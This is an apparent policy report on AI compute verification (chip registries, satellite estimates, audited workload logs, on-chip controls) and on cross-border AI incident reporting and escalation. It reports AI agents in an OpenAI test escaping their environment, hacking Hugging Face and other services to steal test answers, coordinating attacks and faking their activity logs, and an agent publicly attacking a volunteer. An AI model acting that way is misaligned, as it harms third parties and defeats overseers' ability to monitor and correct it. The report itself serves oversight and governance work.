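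Comparing only totals can miss missing chips. If a landlord and a tenant both declare the same 5,000 chips, the double count can hide the absence of 5,000 others. Serial numbers would solve that problem too. But reconciliation cannot find chips that the makers left out of their own reports, and it cannot show what a chip is doing.

An auditor can add up different types of chip by converting them to H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing each chip's peak speed in a low-precision number format by the H100's. Reconciling each type separately and converting afterwards would be safer, because the conversion adds its own error.

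Ansari rates a chip registry as near-term. Analysts can already use customs data to look for chips that reach restricted countries through intermediaries.

### Estimates from outside

Large data centres draw a lot of power and must expel the heat, and outsiders can estimate both from satellite images, infrared images and electricity data. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much Epoch AI could learn about a Chinese site without access to it.

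The site is a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could use. One zone had so few cooling towers that they ruled out powerful AI chips there. In the other two zones, they found four buildings with dense cooling and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment.

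They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicated that the blades were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

The chips can't be seen from above, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from estimates of what Huawei was selling at the time, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100 equivalents, so the 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100 equivalents. Adding the older chips brings the total to 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

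As a plausibility check, they note that the site would hold about 11% of all 910C chips sold by March 2026. This is a fairly weak test, because the sales estimates were already used to work out which chips were there.

An estimate like this could expose a gross misstatement. If Huawei declared 10,000 or 300,000 H100 equivalents at Horinger, a registry would have good reason to question the figure. But a declaration of 50,000 or 120,000 would fall inside the interval, so the 15,000 missing chips in the invented reconciliation could be at this site without anyone outside noticing.

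The images also don't show who is using the chips. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users, and ChinaTalk says the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without information about customers. Power data are also limited, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often detecting training from power data would raise a false alarm. Small training runs may not stand out. Training the open language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than 1% of what a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws.

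Outside estimates of AI compute can already be used for coarse detection, and a government can make them without anyone's permission. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally.

### Auditing company records

To learn what chips are doing, an auditor has to see company records. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work involves, because they need this for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. Software can also use the data to guess the type of work. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

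In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a more thorough system called verified compute allocation disclosures. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between uses, and an independent auditor would check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents the disclosures as the first step toward the group's main aim of slowing down frontier AI.

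*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company would log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code and datasets, and pointers to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For customers' use of a model, it would include the model's name, the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed, and whether the results feed back into training. The company would keep transcripts unless the customer had a no-retention agreement.

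The company would then convert everything to a common unit and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the workloads. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define and has many edge cases.

Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives two illustrative results for a hypothetical company. The second shows the company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

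| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that look for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Adding the customer use that feeds back into training, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%.

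The company might publish such figures every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a share p of the compute in that category belongs to misdescribed projects, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is roughly:

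1 − (1 − p)^n

An audit of 30 projects has a 96% chance of including at least one misdescribed project if a tenth of the compute is misdescribed, but only a 45% chance if a fiftieth is. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was misdescribed.

Lifland would have the auditor confirm that the compute it can see is being used as claimed and that the company has no other compute. Both are weak points in the system, since a company could misdescribe its workloads or leave hardware undeclared. The company's own logs are little help in finding undeclared hardware, but a chip registry would give the auditor an independent total to compare with them.

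Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think the error could be held to about 6%, even under that pressure, if companies and auditors adopted additional auditing measures. This figure is a forecast for a proposed system, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal.

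If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66%, but much less useful for enforcing the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean discuss, because a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths over the limit.

The logs could also help with incidents. In the case of the faulty update, they would show which customer accounts were using the model and when. The proposed fields don't include the data centre, so investigators would need that added to know where the model was running.

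### Inspecting sites

An inspector with a registry entry, a list of serial numbers and a legal right to enter can check that the declared chips are there, and doesn't need to count them all. If 1% of the chips listed at a 100,000-chip site are missing, then by the same formula a random sample of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

Physical inspection is the only one of the six verification mechanisms that Ansari rates as currently deployable. But inspections take a lot of labour, and a visit shows only what was in the building that day. An inspector also cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it.

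Ansari describes a proposal for more demanding inspections, a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. Its top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say the highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Nuclear inspectors can also use detectors at a border to pick up radiation from nuclear material, an advantage chip inspectors would lack.

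Inspectors could leave instruments behind. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes power meters and network monitors that engineers could add to existing hardware. These devices would detect tampering and send their readings to a remote verifier. They would record energy use and communication patterns, but not the content of the computation.

Energy use alone may reveal a good deal about what a GPU is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted states, idling and running a finished model, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including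 training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held and every chip had its own monitor, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor raises constant alarms, which somebody would notice, but if it is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training.

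False alarms are also a political problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, points out that an agreement would soon collapse if every technical fault counted as a deliberate violation. But if a cheat could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, the checks would deter nobody. The post proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. A registry would need the same kind of procedure for unexplained chips.

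### Mechanisms inside the chips

The most intrusive checks would be built into the hardware. The one closest to use verifies a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal must travel both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The software version, which is near-term, would confirm the country in many registry entries, but not the chip's owner or use.

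Counting operations is harder. H100 chips already contain counters that track FLOP, memory access and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari thinks the counters could serve a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies. A treaty between rivals would need a tamper-resistant meter, which still requires R&D.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that even the chip's owner can't look into. It could produce a signed statement about a computation, for example that a developer ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 chip has one. Ansari reports that such environments did not yet support workloads spread across several GPUs, although Nvidia had said a later generation would. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so for now the method suits small checks.

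Proof-of-training protocols would cover the whole training run. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier repeats selected stretches to check whether each leads from one snapshot to the next. Researchers have outlined such protocols but have not yet produced one that is both efficient and provably secure.

The most ambitious design is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All the chip's instructions and data would pass through this guarantee processor, which could then certify how much compute a training run used, which data went into it, or that a certain operation did not take place. If somebody opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible,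 but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection "could take several years". Nobody has published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

Some designs go beyond checking and would let an authority switch chips off. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each block stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects this budget is too tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. A registry of holdings wouldn't need an off-switch, and many governments would object to chips that a foreign authority could disable.

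### What treaties assume

Placed together, Ansari's ratings show that the mature tools are mostly for monitoring and administration.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud records; workload classification with cooperative users; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on reports |
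| Near-term | Customer identity checks; classification that resists disguise; location checks by software; chip registry | Signed statements from existing commercial hardware | Limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Signed statements secure enough for a treaty; proof of training; flexHEG | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
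| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Limits on networking built into the chip |

Ansari names six core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty: on-chip counting, proof of training, flexHEG, physical inspection, off-switches and controls on chipmaking supplies. Only inspection is deployable now, and four of the six still require R&D. Treaty proposals nonetheless tend to assume this technology will be available. The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, relies on chips that stop after a set number of operations.

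Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Governments would have to require the mechanisms while a few companies still make nearly all advanced chips. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. Work begun in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, so the slower schedule would miss the 2032 date.

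*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on verification technology. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a first high-level design, and its author asks readers to find flaws in it before anyone tests it in a laboratory. IFP wants the US government to fund verification research and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

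The treaty gap matters less for a registry than for a cap on training. To check who owns chips and where they are, governments mainly need serial numbers, sales records, location checks and inspectors, all of which Ansari rates as deployable or near-term. The immature tools are mostly for proving what chips were used for.

### Whether partial checks are enough to begin

Some experts doubt that a complete system will ever exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware mechanisms could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts thought two years and tens of millions of dollars would be enough to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic expected "total impossibility".

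The strongest sceptical position, according to Ansari, is Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, like the rest of the internet's machinery. To govern it, a state would need total control over computing networks, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, and it's unclear whether the method can keep up as frontier models grow. Ansari thinks that if it can, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

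Supporters of an early start answer that most compute is still easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. They put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. On this view, a covert project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones, so the checks don't have to catch everything. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split up their work to avoid regulation.

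In the invented reconciliation of a million chips, the last 1% would be 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. Missing them could be a serious failure if the registry is meant to support a ban on training above that level, but it would be a small gap if the registry is meant to list where the world's large models are probably running.

Even the more hopeful researchers would not wait for perfect hardware. Ansari would judge hardware by whether tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards, and wants countries to start coordinating registry standards and customer checks now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests starting with self-reports and audit trails that are hard to falsify. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, gives a reason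 to keep developing the harder tools. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown, whereas better verification would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

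## How incident reports would be collected, matched and passed on across borders

An auditor can take weeks to reconcile a registry's entries. A clearing utility would have less time, because the damage may still be spreading when the first reports arrive. Information clearing would take six steps:

1. Intake: someone who notices a failure reports it.
2. Validation: staff check that the event happened and that an AI system played a part in it.
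3. Matching: they look for other reports with the same cause.
4. Grading: they decide how serious the incident is and whether other countries need to know.
5. Distribution: they warn the governments and firms that can act.
6. Follow-up: they check that somebody has fixed the fault, and they pass on the lessons.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of some of its most capable models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the test answers. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board inside OpenAI's systems and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents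 also faked parts of their activity logs, according to the evaluation group METR.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it announced the breach and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI said on 21 July that two of its models were responsible and pledged to support a joint investigation, as Fatimah reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* places this admission about a week after Hugging Face's announcement.

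At the end of the month, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

For several days, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had the agents that carried it out, but nobody had connected the two. A clearing utility could have compared Hugging Face's report with any from the four other services, but not with one from OpenAI, which hadn't yet realised its own test was the source. To find the source sooner, the utility would have needed to ask every large developer whether its agents had been active against those targets on those dates.

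### What counts as an incident

People can report incidents consistently only if they agree on what an incident is, and the main definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and certain other legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to, defines incidents more widely and includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". The EU's AI Act more narrowly defines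 the "serious incidents" that companies must report as those involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident from January 2026 illustrates the differences. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. The tokens would have let an intruder take over agents' accounts, and some agents had access to payment methods. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, and there is no public evidence that anyone misused the data.

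| Definition | Does a near miss count? | Deadline for reporting | Does the Moltbook exposure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | No, it is a hazard | None | Probably not |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | None | Yes, as Incident 1364 |
| EU "serious incident" | No | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably not |
| California "critical safety incident" | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |

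The OECD and EU entries say "probably" because a lawyer could argue that the exposure itself violated the users' rights.

A utility that relied on national definitions would receive a report of the same event from one country and not from another, so it couldn't treat the lack of a report as a sign that nothing had happened. It could accept reports under the widest definition and label each one with the narrower definitions it also meets, which would avoid waiting for governments to agree on a single definition.

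### Why the law largely missed the breach

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its internal numbers), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident
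- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The first three categories require death, injury or enormous damage, and none of these was reported. The hack came closer to meeting the deception category, because the agents faked their logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have had to find that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law provides no measure for that. New York's law uses the same definition and would probably have produced the same result.

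According to the web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A summary might have described the danger of an escape in general terms, but the company wouldn't have had to list escapes that had happened.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that a company has reason to think its model caused. However, the Code allows a company to leave near misses for its four-weekly updates on an unresolved serious incident, or for a final report up to 60 days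 after the incident is over.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU rules did not require an independent outside investigation, or require OpenAI to share the lessons routinely with other developers. GovAI concludes that existing regimes don't reliably ensure that companies report such failures, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them. The public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that were hacked. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and anything that happens during training, evaluation or internal use. Both changes would have brought the Hugging Face breach clearly within the rules.

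### Intake

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The last column below applies those dimensions to a clearing utility and is not part of their work.

| Dimension | Options | A workable choice for an international utility |
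|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures; holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outside parties, companies, employees, governments | One contact point in each country, plus a direct route for companies |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm | Near misses and harm |
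| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Mandatory at home, voluntary between states at first |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing, with penalties left to governments |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company is less willing to describe its mistakes to an agency that can fine it. They suggest a separate system for each goal. The choice is easier for an international utility than for a national regulator, because the utility could not fine anyone unless states gave it that power, though fear of lawsuits could still keep companies from reporting.

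The utility should accept every type of incident because the type may be unclear at first. The July breach was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety failure in a test for OpenAI. Matching those reports would have been even harder if separate offices had received them.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had come from other sources. AI companies also can't rely on their own monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

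Companies would resist writing a different report for every country. Countries could partly solve this problem by recognising each other's reports, if they agreed on a common form. California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, already lets the state recognise federal reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own, even if reports under those rules don't go to California.

The OECD published a candidate for a shared report format in 2025, a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. The criteria cover basic facts about the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task, with room for other information. A reporter states whether the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, whether people misused it or relied on it too much, and whether the failure was in the data, the model or the wider system. The reporter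 also states how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and which groups were harmed, such as children or businesses. The OECD intends the framework as a global benchmark that countries can adapt to their own laws.

The European Commission's draft template is more exact about products. It calls for the system's EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version, and leaves the root cause for a later report. For a clearing utility, the version number may be more useful on the first day than most of the OECD's 29 answers, because staff can match it immediately. A sensible form would start with a few such fields and collect the rest over the following weeks.

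### Validation

Existing databases do little checking. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, note that the OECD's incident monitor scans over 150,000 news articles a day but doesn't independently verify them. It also favours English-language outlets. The AI Incident Database has human editors, and its guide warns them against too readily believing accusations about companies they dislike.

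The developer usually has better evidence, but outsiders may be unable to check it. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese state were using its Claude Code tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic had developed the tool, and it also detected the misuse, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not check its main claims. A developer's logs may also be wrong, as OpenAI's partly were. A validator would want records from somewhere the agents couldn't reach, such as the victim's servers or the cloud provider.

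Waiting until the cause of an incident is certain would defeat the purpose of a clearing utility. Health authorities notify the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak before they have confirmed its cause. A clearing utility could likewise pass on reports early, marking the AI system's role as known, likely or disputed and updating the label later.

### Matching

Any two reports might share a cause, so n reports give n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. A few people could check the 45 pairs from ten reports in a morning, but a thousand reports give 499,500 pairs. If software wrongly linked one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, a thousand reports would produce about 50 false links. The utility would therefore need precise fields to compare and staff to review the links.

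Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of common cause, each with its own time limit:

- Technical: the same model, dataset or other component fails in several places. Incidents count as related if they fall within about 30 days.
- Contextual: different systems fail in similar settings or harm similar people, as companion chatbots might. The limit is about 60 days.
- Capability: different models independently show the same behaviour, such as excessive flattery. The limit is about 90 days, because it takes longer for such a pattern to emerge.

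A single company can normally detect only the technical kind, and only among its own customers. Detecting the other kinds requires reports from many companies, which is a strong argument for a central body.

Even a technical cause, which should be the easiest kind to find, could be hard to trace from incident reports. In the hypothetical case of the faulty update, the injured firms bought billing and delivery software and may not know which AI model runs inside it. Their reports would name ten software products. To find the model those products share, the utility would have to ask their sellers, or the model's developer would have to come forward.

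Gomez and colleagues report that over a third of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database have no known developer. They also report that even when the developer is known, the record rarely gives the model version. They compare this with medicines, where a report of a side effect can identify the exact batch. A compute registry that included cloud customers could help if investigators knew which machines the harmful traffic came from.

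Time limits can also stop staff from linking related incidents. Gomez and colleagues examined a Russian influence campaign, linked to the military intelligence agency GRU, that appears in the AI Incident Database as four incidents spread over a long period. If each new incident arrives after the limit has expired, staff see four unrelated events. EU rules for banks and other financial firms allow six months for linking incidents with the same apparent cause. A longer limit would produce more false links. It might be better to keep the short limits for automatic matching and let staff reopen old cases when new evidence turns up. In the Russian case, that evidence came from intelligence agencies and journalists, and the AI developers could not have detected the campaign from their own systems.

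### Grading

After matching, someone has to decide whether to escalate the incident, which means passing it from a national authority to other states or an international body. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in sequence, for choosing whether to escalate the incident, send an alert, or discard it.

1. **Was AI a causal factor?** If the answer is no, with reasonable confidence, discard the incident. If the evidence is weak, keep it and investigate further.
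2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework formally excludes no field, so every incident continues.
3. **Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?** There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system. Any one means escalate.
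4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If so, add up the harm from the related incidents and treat them as one.
5. **Has serious harm occurred?** The assessor first checks whether the harm falls into one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy. If it reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category, escalate.
6. **Does its spread call for international coordination?** Escalate if harm has occurred in at least two countries. If it has occurred in only one but is still spreading towards others, escalate if containing it requires action abroad or if the harm is irreversible. Otherwise send an alert.
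7. **Will irreversible harm have effects abroad?** If so, escalate, even if the incident itself has stopped spreading.
8. **Was it a serious near miss?** If the event could have reached level 4 or 5, and the same fault could affect other developers or countries, send an alert. If not, discard it.

For criterion 7, the framework divides recovery into four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and repairing the damage to institutions and society. At each layer, D is the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). An assessor starts with the highest value of D that fits the first reports and lowers it as evidence comes in. The reasoning is that an authority can stand down after a false alarm, but may lose its only chance to act if it downgrades an incident too early.

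The made-up case would escalate at criterion 6 because firms in ten countries have suffered harm. This escalation depends on matching reports from different countries, since an authority that knew only about its own firms might see a local fault that was no longer spreading and discard the report.

The criteria predate the Hugging Face breach, but criterion 3 would probably have covered it. OpenAI could hardly have confirmed that it could stop the agents when it did not know they were attacking another company. Reporting the breach would not have required proof of injury or a billion dollars in damage, whereas California's law largely requires such proof.

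### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to altered versions of them. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | 5: severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | 6: spread |
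| Moltbook database exposure | Alert | 8: near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | 6: spread |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a software volunteer who rejected its code | Alert | 8: near miss |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | 1: cause |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | 2: scope |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's chats | Discard | 1: cause |
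| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | 5: severity |
| Russian-linked websites plant false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5: severity |

The Moltbook exposure is the best one to follow through the whole procedure, because it reaches the end:

1. Confidence that AI was a cause is low to medium, since an exposed database is close to an ordinary security fault. The incident stays in.
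2. Nothing excludes it.
3. It involves no weapon, no stolen weights and no loss of control by a developer.
4. There is no earlier related incident.
5. There is harm to privacy and possibly to finances, but only at level 2 or 3, because Moltbook closed the hole before any known misuse.
6. The harm is not spreading.
7. There is no irreversible harm with effects abroad.
8. A criminal who had found the database first could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness. The result is an alert.

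This result depends on whether anyone else got in before Wiz did, which only Moltbook could establish. In one altered version, thieves use the tokens to make payments, and the incident escalates at criterion 5. An assessor without access to Moltbook's logs couldn't tell the two versions apart.

Small changes in the facts would alter other results too. If an AI model had helped to make the ricin, the case would have escalated immediately at criterion 3. If a chatbot had encouraged the Canadian attacker, the shooting would have passed criterion 1 and gone on to a full assessment. The procedure should take such facts into account, but investigators often learn them last.

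The scoring was less dependable than the sequence of steps. Gomez and colleagues rate both the Grok images and the psychological harm at level 3 in one part of their paper and at level 4 or above in another. Either score leads to escalation, but if one team can't score an incident consistently, national authorities in different countries are likely to disagree more. The severity scale works best for deaths, injuries and money. It has no good measure of distress or humiliation and gives no extra weight when children are harmed.

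The team also applied the framework inconsistently in the military case. It discarded the targeting systems as out of scope, although the framework excludes no field and these systems would have been the most severe incident in the set. Gomez and colleagues suggest referring such cases elsewhere, which would at least leave a record.

Chronic harm is harder to fit into this system. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of risks such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Harm like this crosses borders every week, so criterion 6 would keep the case escalated forever. Banks also face constant fraud, and they raise the alarm when losses exceed an expected range. Gomez and colleagues want AI companies to do the same, but the companies would first need a common way to measure these harms.

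The ten incidents show that the order of the criteria is useful, since a case that the severity test misses can still qualify by its spread or as a near miss. They can't show how often the framework would fail in regular use, because there are only ten and the framework's designers chose and judged them.

### When to tell other countries

States already have legal duties to warn each other about disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations of 2005, nuclear accidents under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and air accidents under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

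| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations | At least two of four tests met, or any case of four named diseases | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
| Nuclear convention | An accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and matter for safety there | At once | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Annex 13 | An aircraft accident or serious incident | As quickly as possible | The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and made; for larger aircraft, also the UN's aviation agency, ICAO |

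The four health tests are whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Countries report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza without applying the tests. Criterion 3 in the AI framework is modelled on this exception.

States adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It has the simplest trigger, which is whether radiation could cross a border, regardless of how bad the accident is at home. The seven-level scale for nuclear accidents came four years later and is used to inform the public, not to trigger notification. AI authorities could likewise warn each other first and argue about severity afterwards, which would avoid much of the trouble with scoring.

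Annex 13 is the most useful model for deciding whom to tell. The country where an aircraft crashes notifies the countries that can explain the crash, including those that designed and built the aircraft. In the made-up case, an equivalent rule would require notifying the country where the developer trained the model and the country that hosts it, since authorities there could get the faulty copy shut down. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents in which an accident nearly happened. Its investigations aim to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame.

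All three set a faster pace than AI law does. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days, longer than the 12 days between the first attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission. The EU's rules for critical sectors such as energy and banking come closer, requiring an early warning within 24 hours of a significant cyber incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A network of national authorities called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response when a cyber incident seriously affects at least two member states or is too much for one to handle alone. It handles AI failures only when they are also cyber incidents.

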